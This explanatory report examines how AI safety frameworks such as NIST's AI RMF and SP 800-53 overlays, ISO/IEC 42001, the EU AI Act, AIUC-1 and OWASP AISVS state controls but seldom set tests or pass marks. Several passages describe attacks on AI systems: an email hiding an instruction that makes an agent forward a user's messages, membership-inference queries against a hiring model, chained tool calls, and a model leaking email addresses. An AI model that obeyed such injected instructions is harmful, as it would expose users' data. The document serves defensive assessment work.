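# Why AI safety frameworks specify controls but rarely say how to test them

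## What a control is and what a test of one contains

An AI safety or security framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. Governments, standards bodies, industry groups and AI developers publish them, and controls make up much of their content. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a risk. Examples include a filter on a model's outputs, a limit on who may copy the model, and a board that reviews each release. Computer security uses the word more narrowly. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, a 2014 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes controls as the safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

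Many AI frameworks list controls without stating how to test whether they work or what result would count as failure. For example, an AI developer might adopt the control "Monitor outputs for misuse." The developer could meet this control by having one employee skim a few dozen conversations each quarter, or by running an automated classifier over every reply and suspending accounts within the hour. It is hard to see how it could break the rule except by not monitoring at all.

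Here is the same control with a test attached (the numbers are invented, and choosing good ones is a problem of its own):

> Each month, a team that did not build the monitor plants 400 examples of listed kinds of misuse in ordinary traffic. The monitor must flag at least 380 of them, and a reviewer must open each flag within 24 hours. If either requirement is not met, the control has failed, and the company has 30 days to repair it and repeat the test.

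A company can fail this control, and an outsider with the results could see that it had failed. The control may still be a bad one, because the list of misuse might omit the most dangerous kinds. The added text is an assessment procedure, the written steps an assessor follows to decide whether a control is in place and working. The figures of 380 flags and 24 hours are its pass/fail criterion, a rule fixed before the test for deciding which results pass and which fail.

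Real controls often fall somewhere between these two wordings. The nearest equivalent in NIST's security catalogue concerns user accounts. Its current text, given in FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, a page from the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, requires an organisation to monitor accounts for "organization-defined atypical usage" and report what it finds to people it also names. The details left for the organisation to fill in are called organisation-defined parameters. Once a company has chosen its own threshold for atypical usage, say "more than 1,000 queries an hour", an assessor can check whether the company watches for that.

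### What it means for a control to work

Saying that a control works can mean three things. Design effectiveness is whether the control would reduce the risk if it ran as written. A misuse monitor that reads only English is poorly designed to catch misuse in Hindi, however reliably it runs. Operating effectiveness is whether the control ran as written over a stated period. If an engineer switched the monitor off for nine days in March to speed up replies, it did not operate effectively in the first quarter, even if its design is excellent. Outcome effectiveness is whether harm became rarer or smaller because of the control. A well-designed monitor can run all year without reducing fraud if the fraudsters move to another company's model.

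Evidence of one kind cannot replace evidence of another. A complete set of logs can prove that the monitor ran every day without showing whether it could catch anything. Outcomes are the hardest to establish because the assessor must estimate how much harm would have happened without the control.

NIST defines overall effectiveness as the extent to which controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. These criteria correspond only roughly to design, operating and outcome effectiveness. A control is implemented correctly if it follows its specification, even if the specification is poor. NIST also judges the outcome "with respect to meeting the security and privacy requirements", which does not necessarily mean fewer break-ins.

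Requirements can also be divided into process and performance requirements. A process requirement obliges an organisation to carry out an activity, such as a risk assessment, whatever the result. A performance requirement obliges it to reach a stated result but leaves the method open. NIST (2026) includes both kinds in a draft outline that adapts its security controls to predictive AI, such as a system that screens job applicants. The outline has organisations scan for vulnerabilities when they deploy the system, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals they set from their own risk assessment. This is a process requirement because an organisation can meet it by scanning on schedule, however many weaknesses it finds.

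The same outline comes closer to a performance requirement when it covers quality metrics, because NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss them. But these metrics are also "organization-defined", so the requirement is only as demanding as the values an organisation chooses. A developer could measure its finished model first and then set the threshold just below the result.

### Inside the procedure for least privilege

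NIST lists its controls in Special Publication (SP) 800-53 and explains how assessors should check them in a separate companion, SP 800-53A. NIST (2022) issued the fifth revision of the companion in January 2022, replacing the 2014 manual, and patched it in November 2023. The companion is a useful example because few documents of its kind go into as much detail.

AC-06, least privilege, is one of the best-known controls in the catalogue. Its one-sentence statement requires organisations to give users, and programs acting for users, only the authorised access they need for their assigned tasks. For example, a payroll clerk can open salary records but cannot reconfigure the firewall. The base control has no blanks to fill in, and FedRAMP adds no guidance or values to it, but FedRAMP does fill blanks in some of the control's extensions. In one extension, NIST lets each organisation decide which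 software must never run with higher privileges than the person using it, and FedRAMP specifies all software except what the documentation expressly exempts.

The full Revision 5 entry is in grokify's *AC*, a web page that reposts NIST's data. A discussion follows the control statement and explains, among other things, that the principle covers system processes as well as people. The next part is the determination statement, which the assessor has to judge true or false. Assessors read it after the words "determine if", and for AC-06 it restates the control in the passive voice as "the principle of least privilege is employed", followed by the same conditions.

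An assessor who takes that sentence literally would have to fail an organisation for one forgotten account among 10,000, and few large organisations could pass. A more lenient assessor might accept a whole department with administrator rights if the organisation has a policy on least privilege. NIST gives no figure for where to draw the line between these readings.

The rest of the entry lists ways to find out. SP 800-53A has three methods, and under each one NIST lists objects the assessor can apply it to.

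| Method | What the assessor does | Objects listed for AC-06 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reviews, inspects or analyses material | Access control policy, least-privilege procedures, list of access rights, configuration settings, audit records, security plan, other records |
| Interview | Holds discussions with individuals or groups | People who define privileges, security staff, system and network administrators |
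| Test | Exercises a mechanism or activity and compares actual with expected behaviour | Mechanisms that implement least privilege |

The last row has one entry. NIST defines a test as taking place "under specified conditions", but for AC-06 it specifies neither the conditions nor the expected behaviour, so the assessor has to devise both. NIST deliberately left detailed test scripts, which depend on the particular operating system or application, outside the scope of the 2014 manual. Supplementary NIST material, outlined in *Assessment Cases Overview*, did give assessors action steps for each determination.

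Assessors can also choose which of the listed methods and objects to use. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), which adapts the SP 800-53A procedures for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government information, sets no expected number of either. The organisation also chooses the depth and coverage of each method according to how much assurance it wants. In the 2014 manual, both range from basic through focused to comprehensive. One assessor could therefore follow the procedure by reading the policy and talking to an administrator, and another by logging in as a payroll clerk and trying to open 50 things a clerk should not see. For some controls, NIST lists no test. For the rule that users must log out when they expect to be away, for example, it lists only documents to examine and people to interview.

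At the end, the assessor records one of two findings. Ross and Pillitteri explain that "satisfied" means the assessment objective has been met with a fully acceptable result. "Other than satisfied" indicates potential anomalies that the organisation may need to address. It can also mean that the assessor could not get enough information to decide, so a company with missing paperwork can receive the same finding as one with a broken control.

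The two possible findings in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) look very much like pass and fail, although NIST rejected the idea that assessments are about "simple pass/fail results" when it announced the draft of the current revision. AC-06 lacks a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing between the two findings.

Other procedures in the same family do have one. Ross and Pillitteri describe how to assess a requirement on privileged accounts, the powerful accounts that administrators use. The assessor determines whether the organisation has defined which people or roles may hold such accounts, whether it restricts the accounts to them, and whether it requires the holders to use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The second check is almost mechanical, because the assessor compares the organisation's list of permitted roles with the system's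 list of privileged accounts. If only system administrators may hold a privileged account and an intern in marketing has one, the requirement is not satisfied, and two assessors would probably agree. The weakness is that the organisation wrote the list of permitted roles itself and could have made it longer.

### Why "satisfied" does not mean "secure"

A finding of "satisfied" for AC-06 can establish that an organisation has a least-privilege policy, that its settings match the policy and that its staff know about it. It does not establish that the control stops an attacker. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6*, a table that matches the control to known attack techniques, lists least privilege as a protection against many of them, including the theft of access tokens (the digital passes that a system issues to a logged-in user) and the creation of new accounts. The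 AC-06 procedure mentions none of these techniques, so an assessor can complete it without trying any of them.

AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions by itself, illustrate the difference. NIST's 2026 outline extends least privilege to them and suggests that organisations consider giving training pipelines and monitoring agents their own unshared identities, but it adds this as discussion, with no test or threshold. Suppose a company gives an agent an account that can only read customers' emails and send replies. The assessor compares these permissions with the agent's task and finds none that it doesn't need. The assessor then tries to open the payroll database from the agent's account and is denied access. The assessor correctly concludes that AC-06 is satisfied. The next day, an outsider sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last 100 messages to an outside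 address. The agent can follow this instruction using only the two permissions it already has.

The trade publication SC Media describes a related failure, in which an agent gives classified files to unauthorised users after passing a vulnerability scan. The scan covered malicious code and leaked credentials, but nobody had tested whether the document search returned only files that each user was authorised to see. The article recommends testing every rule by creating the situation that the rule exists to prevent. For document search, the tester writes queries aimed at files outside the user's authorisation and confirms that the system blocks them before any text reaches the model. For agents that use software tools, the tester builds chains of calls in which each call is permitted but the chain as a whole exceeds the agent's remit.

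These are full tests, with conditions and an expected result, and they go well beyond AC-06. However, the article doesn't specify how many attempts a tester must make before stopping. A search system that blocks 20 crafted queries may still let the twenty-first through.

An AC-06 assessment still has some use. If the assessor finds that every employee has administrator rights, that is strong evidence of weakness, since a control that is absent can't stop an attacker. An assessor may also attack the system as part of a "test", and the same catalogue includes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, as a control. But the finding is "satisfied" whether the assessor spent a week attacking the system or an afternoon reading its policies, so someone who sees only the finding cannot tell how the assessor reached it.

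### Four questions to ask of a framework

The AC-06 procedure covers some parts of a test well and omits others, and the same is likely true of any framework that lists controls. Readers can find the gaps by asking four questions.

1. **Does it name the evidence?** An answer identifies the records, settings or people that an assessor should consult. For AC-06 NIST does this at length, though as a menu.
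2. **Does it name the test?** An answer describes something that a person does to the system or the organisation, under what conditions, and what should happen. For AC-06 NIST names the mechanism to exercise and leaves the rest to the assessor.
3. **Does it name the threshold?** An answer is a number or rule, fixed beforehand, that separates passing from failing. AC-06 has none. The privileged-accounts requirement has one that the organisation writes for itself, which is best counted as half an answer.
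4. **Does it name who decides?** An answer identifies who carries out the assessment and who has the authority to declare a failure. In the 2014 manual NIST makes the owners of a system primarily responsible for assessing its security controls, under the oversight of the official who authorises the system to operate. The 2021 announcement allows for both self-assessment and independent assessment.

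The plan for testing the misuse monitor with 400 planted examples covers the first three questions well but the fourth only partly. It assigns the test to a team that did not build the monitor, but it doesn't name anyone who can declare the control a failure against the company's wishes.

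## What government and international standards ask for

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out what a system is for and whom it might harm), measure (analyse and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 subcategories under these functions, each a sentence or two about something that should be true of the organisation or its AI system.

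Many of the subcategories work like controls. In Measure 1.2, for example, NIST asks organisations to assess the "effectiveness of existing controls" regularly. NIST is asking them to test every control, but it doesn't explain what would make one effective. A company could argue that it has complied if it asks its engineers once a year whether the misuse monitor still seems to work.

NIST asks organisations to document something in about half of the 72 subcategories of its AI Risk Management Framework, and it sets no numerical limit in any of them. An organisation meets Measure 2.11, a typical example, by evaluating fairness and bias and recording the results. A company could satisfy it by finding and recording that its customer-service chatbot gives wrong answers twice as often in Tamil as in English. Under other subcategories, the company would then prioritise the risk and plan a response,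 but NIST allows it to respond by accepting the risk.

Measure 2.6, the most demanding, says that the system "to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe", that its remaining risk stays within the organisation's risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely. This is a performance requirement, because a system that is too risky does not meet it. However, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says that organisations should define a reasonable level themselves where no law or industry guideline sets one.

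Suppose two companies sell chatbots that check medical symptoms, and each chatbot misses one emergency in 200. If the first company tolerates one miss in 100 and the second tolerates one in 1,000, only the first meets this part of Measure 2.6. The second fails because it set a stricter limit, even though its customers face the same danger.

The framework does better on who carries out the assessment. Measure 1.3 calls for independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. But nobody outside the organisation has authority to declare a failure, and organisations may pick which of the 72 subcategories to apply, so hearing that a company "follows the AI RMF" doesn't tell you which ones it has adopted.

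### The Playbook and the generative AI profile

One of the framework's companion documents, NIST's Playbook, is an online collection of suggested actions for each subcategory. For Measure 1.2, the Playbook's *Measure* page suggests assessing existing metrics and controls "on a regular basis", which mostly repeats the subcategory. But it also suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for a system's performance, plan what to do when the system goes beyond them, and use separate testing teams. The Playbook also lists questions whose answers an organisation can document, such as which metrics it has developed and why it chose them.

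A company that wanted to test its misuse monitor would learn from NIST's Playbook that it should set a limit on missed misuse, keep records of errors and give the testing to people who did not build the monitor. The Playbook doesn't explain how to plant examples of misuse in ordinary traffic or how many the monitor should catch. Organisations can also use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, since NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety".

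The second companion, released in July 2024, is a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In it, NIST comes closer to asking for a pass/fail criterion. One suggested action is to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them when deciding whether to deploy a system. Another is to write a test plan before developing a highly capable model, so that organisations can check periodically for dangerous capabilities in areas such as chemical and biological weapons or hacking. A third is to devise a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk.

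An organisation that took all three actions would have a threshold, a test plan and a way to stop, but it would have to write each of them itself. For example, a developer could decide that its model needs to refuse only half of all requests for help with nerve agents. That figure would be hard to defend, because NIST wants thresholds to reflect measurements of the model's capabilities and risks, but the action on thresholds contains no figure that would rule it out.

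NIST is now revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, which would not add a test to any subcategory. The project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also announces a profile for critical infrastructure, and NIST released a concept note for it in April 2026. Because it covers a single sector, the profile could in principle set limits that a general framework cannot.

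### The SP 800-53 overlays for AI

NIST's other main project on AI controls is a set of overlays, which adapt its security catalogue, SP 800-53, to particular technologies or settings. Writing an overlay involves selecting controls, filling in organisation-defined parameters, changing the wording where necessary and adding guidance. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents working alone or together, and AI developers. It does not require organisations to use them.

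The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), a change in terminology only. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST left its earlier documents unchanged.

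The most detailed text on the project page is still the January 2026 outline for predictive AI. NIST had first aimed to publish a draft of its first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST moved the target to the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and planned to finish the series in 2027. As of its October update, the project page lists no later draft. The final overlays could therefore differ from the outline, and NIST asked reviewers to comment on the outline's structure in particular.

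The outline proposes a template for every control in an overlay. It has fields for:

- the control's number and name
- whether the control belongs to NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, those where a security failure would do serious harm
- the stages of the AI life cycle to which it applies
- assumptions, such as that the organisation already runs a related control
- tailoring, which covers parameters, wording, discussion, related controls and references
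- the identifiers of relevant attacks, taken from a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

There is no field for an assessment procedure or for a result that would count as failure.

NIST filled in the template for 11 sample controls and did not change the requirement in any of them. For ten, it changed only the explanatory discussion. For the eleventh, vulnerability scanning, it also set the parameter for when to scan. The determination statements in SP 800-53A follow the requirement, so an assessor would check the same statements even if the organisation ignored everything the overlay adds to the discussion.

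In its entry on impact analyses, which organisations carry out before they change a system, NIST warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior" and extends the analysis to machine learning libraries and data pipelines. A security team used to ordinary software might well have missed these. But NIST does not state how large a change in behaviour should stop an update, or how to measure that change.

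### Whether SP 800-53A fills the gap

One could argue that the overlays don't need their own procedures. Every control in the outline comes from SP 800-53, and SP 800-53A already tells assessors how to check those controls, so repeating the procedures would only make the overlays longer. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives this view some support by noting that many organisations already use SP 800-53 and have processes "to assess the effectiveness of the controls".

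The reply is persuasive for the ordinary parts of an AI system. A server that holds a model still has accounts, passwords and settings, which an assessor can check as on any other server. The reply may not work for attacks on the model itself.

One such attack uses the model to extract information about its training data. The outline deals with it under SC-07(10), which covers exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of information from a system. This control should support the reply, because it already includes a test. In the SP 800-53 catalogue, it requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency the organisation chooses. Under SP 800-53A, the assessor determines whether the organisation has done each.

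A company might use a predictive model trained on past applicants' records to screen job applicants, one of the two uses that NIST describes in the outline. Every quarter, a tester tries to email a marked file of these records out of the company, upload it to a website and copy it to an outside server. The company's security tools block every attempt. An assessor reads the reports, sees that the tests took place on schedule and records the control as "satisfied".

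An attacker then submits thousands of slightly different applications through the company's public website and watches which ones the model accepts, to try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. No file leaves the company, and each application looks ordinary. The quarterly tests could not have detected this attack because the tester never queried the model.

NIST anticipated this problem. In the outline, it assumes that boundary protections will stop the loss of training data "as a function of application usage", and it suggests that testers look for places where an attacker can feed in data to draw more out. It also attaches five attack identifiers to the control. The overlay improves on the base procedure because an assessor who read this would know that moving marked files was not enough to test the control.

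The assessor would still have to decide how much the tester should know at the start, how many queries to allow, and how much recovered information counts as a failure. The tester's starting knowledge could determine the result. The outline quotes NIST's attack taxonomy, which says that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". A tester who starts with half of an applicant's record may recover the rest, but one who starts without any of it may recover nothing. The outline would allow a company that wanted a good result to choose a tester with no starting knowledge.

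The reply has two other weaknesses. Six of the 11 sample controls, including SC-07(10), are outside the moderate baseline that NIST assumes an organisation has already implemented, so an organisation can use SP 800-53 for years without ever assessing them. NIST also invites reviewers to propose controls that are not in SP 800-53, and SP 800-53A would have no procedure for such a control until NIST wrote one.

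The attack identifiers may be the best place to add tests, since each one refers to an attack that a tester could try. NIST (2026) is extending this work to AI agents in a draft taxonomy, released on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December. It intends the taxonomy to inform future guides for assessing the security of AI systems. Testers would still need a rule for how many of the attacks a system must withstand, and under what conditions.

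### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for certifiers

International standards bodies instead concentrate on how an organisation runs its processes. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the safety policies of five AI developers with international standards on risk management, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. They found the standards more systematic than the developers' policies. For example, the standards emphasise justifying the criteria used to judge a risk and evaluating how effective particular techniques are. But Ziosi and colleagues also found that the standards "frequently remain abstract" and were not designed with the most capable AI models in mind.

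ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation handles AI. Its Annex A lists 38 controls. An organisation compares them with the measures it has chosen for its own risks and justifies any control it leaves out. One control covers verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The organisation must define and document its measures for both and specify criteria for using them.

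The standard requires the organisation to have a test but lets it decide what the test is. Suppose the recruitment company decides to check its model's accuracy on 500 old applications before each release. It documents the method, sets a minimum accuracy of 70% and keeps the results. An auditor can confirm all of this without judging whether 70% is good enough, or whether the company should also have tested for the extraction of applicants' data. But if the company skips the check before a release, the auditor can report that it has broken its own rule. The standard is therefore better suited to finding failures to follow a procedure than weaknesses in the procedure's design.

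ISO/IEC 42001 is clearer about who assesses an organisation. Organisations must audit themselves, and they can also hire an outside body to certify them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, covering matters such as what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. These requirements concern the certifier's competence and conduct, so they can exclude an auditor who knows nothing about machine learning, but a competent auditor still works from criteria the client has set.

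### European standards

The EU's AI Act asks for a pass/fail criterion more clearly than any other document in this section. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their intended purpose. A provider that measured its system first and chose a threshold afterwards would break this rule. But the Act does not set the thresholds, and for accuracy and robustness it asks only for an "appropriate" level.

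Harmonised standards are supposed to add the detail. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards through a joint committee, with separate ones for subjects such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. The work has run late. The first of the new drafts, prEN 18286 on quality management, reached public enquiry in October 2025 and mainly concerns a provider's processes. The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

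Under the EU AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment. An outside body must assess some biometric systems. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice.

ETSI, a third European standards body, has written a baseline security standard for AI models and systems, EN 304 223. It is based on a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. One of its 13 principles covers testing. Developers must test models and systems for security before releasing them, and operators must test before deployment. ETSI also recommends using independent testers with relevant skills.

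One of ETSI's recommendations addresses the same risk as NIST's exfiltration control. It asks developers to evaluate a model's outputs to make sure that users cannot reconstruct private details of the model or its training data. This improves on the base control in SP 800-53, because the recruitment company could not satisfy it by trying to email a marked file. But ETSI does not say how hard the tester should try or how much a user may learn before the model fails.

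### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify is the only one of these frameworks that comes with software to run tests. The government launched it in 2022, and a foundation now maintains it as an open-source project. It has two parts. In the process checks, a company answers a list of questions, such as whether it has a procedure for human oversight, and cites supporting documents. In the technical tests, the company loads a model and test data into the software, which measures fairness, robustness and how much each input contributes to the model's results.

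To test fairness, the recruitment company would supply past applications with known outcomes and tell the software which groups to compare. The software would then calculate error rates for each group. It might find that the model wrongly rejects 12% of suitable applicants under 40 and 19% of those over 40. An outsider with the same model and data could repeat the calculation. Most documents in this section don't make that kind of check possible.

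AI Verify has no threshold for judging whether a gap of seven percentage points is acceptable. Its designers chose not to set ethical standards, so the software produces a report and the company decides what to do about it. The original technical tests were built for models that classify things or predict numbers. For large language models, the foundation offers a separate tool, Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks and tries to provoke harmful answers. Like the fairness result, a benchmark score doesn't show whether a model is acceptable unless somebody has set a passing score beforehand.

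### Where the tests are

A standard's test methods may be in a companion document, as SP 800-53A is to SP 800-53, so these documents shouldn't be judged by their main text alone. ETSI has used the same arrangement for internet-connected consumer devices. EN 303 645 states the security requirements, and TS 103 701 explains how to test each one. ETSI's guide to its AI requirements, TR 104 128, instead gives examples of how to meet them. To test whether those requirements have been met, an assessor needs a conformance specification like TS 103 701.

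The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 have companion documents, the Playbook and ISO/IEC 42006, but neither companion gives an assessor a test with a defined passing result. For the overlays, SP 800-53A supplies procedures for ordinary security but little for attacks that use the model's normal inputs and outputs. In the table, "own" means the organisation writes the item itself.

| Document | Names the evidence? | Names the test? | Names the threshold? | Names who decides? |
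|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF with Playbook | Partly: many records, all optional | No: suggests that organisations choose methods | Own risk tolerance | Partly: executives, advised by assessors who did not build the system |
| Generative AI profile | Partly: policies and plans | Own test plan | Own minimum for deployment | Left to the organisation |
| SP 800-53 overlays (2026 outline) | Yes, in SP 800-53A | Partly: general methods in SP 800-53A, some ideas in the overlay | No, apart from own parameters | Yes, through NIST's existing assessment process |
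| ISO/IEC 42001 with 42006 | Yes: documented processes and results | Own | Own | Yes: internal auditors and, for a certificate, an outside body |
| EU AI Act and draft standards | Yes: technical documentation | Partly: requires testing before a system goes on the market | Own, but fixed before the test | Yes: usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Partly | Partly: says when to test and some of what to look for | No | Partly: recommends independent testers |
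| AI Verify | Yes: documents for each process check | Yes, for the properties that the software measures | No | The company, which may share its report |

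## Industry control catalogues and AI certificates

Industry groups and companies publish their own AI control catalogues, some of which lead to a certificate. Customers may rely on a certificate without reading anything behind it, so it matters whether a company can lose its certificate by doing badly on a test.

Four catalogues stand out. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix for AI systems that run in the cloud. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1 for AI agents and sells insurance for them. OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). HITRUST, a company that certifies organisations' information security, offers an AI certificate as an add-on to its existing ones.

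### A catalogue for managers and a standard for testers

The AI Controls Matrix is the largest of the four. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. A new domain covers the security of models themselves, including the protection of their weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to copy to steal a model. The package also contains 320 self-assessment questions and separate auditing guidelines for different kinds of organisation, such as model developers and their customers.

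One of the controls, A&A-02, reads in full: "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." It sets a threshold that a company fails if its last audit was 14 months ago. In its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, the Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the company does not rely only on its suppliers' audits, and to examine its written procedures for scheduling and carrying out its own. But the control covers only whether an audit took place, so an audit that found 50 serious faults would still satisfy it.

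Other controls in the matrix are harder to judge. A&A-01 requires a company to do seven things with its audit policies, including approving, communicating and applying them. If a company has approved its policies but told nobody about them, the auditor has to decide whether partial compliance is enough. The *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* give auditors some steps, such as confirming that policies exist specifically for models and that the company tracks their versions. They also advise auditors to use professional judgement, because the technology and its regulation are changing quickly.

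OWASP's AISVS 1.0, by contrast, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, each worded so that someone can check it objectively by testing, inspection or audit. Requirement C9.4.3, for example, reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Credentials are the keys or passwords an agent uses to prove its identity, and rotating them means replacing them regularly to limit how long a thief can use a stolen one.

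A tester can check this in an afternoon by comparing the rotation schedule with the dates on the keys. If the schedule requires a new key every 90 days and an agent is using one that is 200 days old, the system fails the check. OWASP's companion wiki lists audit steps, tools and evidence to collect for each requirement, and serves much the same purpose as SP 800-53A does for NIST's catalogue.

As with NIST's requirement on privileged accounts, however, the company sets the rule itself, and the wording of C9.4.3 would allow a ten-year schedule. OWASP sorts its requirements into three levels, from a baseline for every AI system to a level for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. A customer can therefore ask for a more demanding set of checks, but not for a shorter schedule under C9.4.3.

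AISVS is also narrower than the AI Controls Matrix. OWASP states that it is not a governance framework and refers readers to the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 for governance. Some of the vagueness in A&A-01 comes from its subject, because a management catalogue has to cover questions such as whether a company's audit policies are any good, which are hard to reduce to a single check.

The Alliance's certificate scheme does not add a test at its first level, so a company can be listed without anyone having tested its controls. *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) explains that a company applies for STAR for AI Level 1 by filling in the self-assessment questionnaire and submitting it to a public registry.

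### Whether a company can fail C002

Six of the 51 requirements in force in the AIUC-1 standard call for outside testing, in most cases at least every three months. AIUC included the standard's requirements and controls in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

C002 deals with the company's own testing. It must "conduct internal testing of AI systems prior to deployment", across its categories of risk, whenever it makes a change that needs formal review or approval. myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing*, a copy of the control with its evidence list, describes it as mandatory, with a frequency of every 12 months. The core evidence has three parts:

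- test results, with the problems found and their severity
- a risk assessment, with decisions about what to do
- a sign-off from the accountable person, with reasons.

For example, a retailer might be about to update a customer-service agent that can pay refunds of up to $200. Staff run 500 test conversations, and in 90 the agent pays a refund the customer is not entitled to. They record the results and rate the problem as severe. The risk assessment estimates the likely losses and proposes a fix in January. The head of product approves the release, explaining that the company needs the new agent for Christmas and can afford the losses until the fix.

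The retailer has complied with C002. It has all three records, and 90 bad refunds out of 500 do not breach any limit in the control. A competitor whose agent made no mistakes would not have complied if its staff had lost the test results. C002 is a process requirement, so a company violates it by not testing or by releasing an agent without anyone taking responsibility, but not by testing, seeing bad results and releasing the agent anyway.

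One optional item is stricter. A company may show that its software pipeline blocks a release unless the tests pass, but the company chooses the tests and the passing score.

Another of the standard's controls, E004, requires a company to define which changes need approval. AIUC gives a change of "+/-10% performance on evals" as an example. If the retailer adopted that figure, a manager would have to approve any update that raised or lowered its score by 12%. The figure determines when someone has to make a decision, but it doesn't limit what they can decide. E004 also affects when C002 requires a test, because a change that needs no approval needs no test under C002.

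D003 covers the actions an agent takes through software tools, such as paying refunds. The retailer must restrict the agent to approved functions, check the details of each action before it goes through, and cap transactions. Without a cap, the retailer would fail. With a $200 cap, an auditor could still argue that 90 bad refunds show the safeguards are inadequate, and the retailer could reply that it has every safeguard on the list. AIUC doesn't specify an error rate that would settle the argument.

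The wording of many AIUC-1 requirements creates the same difficulty. A006 is titled "Prevent PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information), which sounds like a performance requirement. But its text requires a company to establish safeguards to prevent leaks, and a company can do that and still leak PII. For F002, which covers catastrophic misuse such as help with biological weapons, the core evidence is the model developer's own test results. The retailer could submit another company's report on the underlying model, and AIUC doesn't specify what the results have to be.

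The outside tests would probably find the refund problem, because D004 covers tool calls. The retailer must appoint a qualified tester, have the tests done every quarter, and record the results and any repairs. Under B001, which covers deliberate attacks, it should also have a process for using the findings to improve its safeguards, for example by giving each repair an owner and a deadline. None of the six requirements for outside testing has a pass mark.

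A bad result can still hurt the retailer through the certification process. According to AIUC, accredited auditors assess the controls and AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC helps the company close gaps before the tests begin. *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, advises applicants to show that their controls withstood the attacks or that they fixed the weaknesses and retested. It also warns that failing a quarterly test puts the certificate at risk. But Mindgard found no public procedure for what happens after a failure, such as how long a company has to fix the problem.

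So the retailer could satisfy C002 and still be refused a certificate, but the refusal would rest on AIUC's judgement. A customer cannot tell from the standard whether 90 bad refunds, or even nine, would be too many.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows that a firmer rule is possible by turning the risk behind A006 into a graded test. It uses published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. Researchers gave the model email addresses and measured how often it revealed them. The model revealed none when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. The paper puts any rate of 60% or more in its top severity band, and the worst result sets the grade, so the model received an E, the lowest grade.

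Using the worst result makes sense here because the average of 45% would hide how quickly the model's protection collapsed. But the thresholds are a first attempt, and a company would lose its certificate over an E only if a certifier adopted a rule requiring it. Eticas, the auditing firm behind the paper, also has not published the thresholds for its other tests.

### A certificate with a pass mark

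HITRUST is the only one of the four with a numerical pass mark for its certificate. Its guidance (HITRUST, 2024) adds up to 44 AI security requirements to an ordinary HITRUST assessment, in areas such as access control, logging and incident management. The ai1 certificate requires evidence that the company has implemented the requirements. For ai2, the assessor also scores the company's written policies and procedures. The average score across the AI requirements must reach 83 for ai1 and 62 for ai2, but the two pass marks aren't directly comparable because the assessments score different things.

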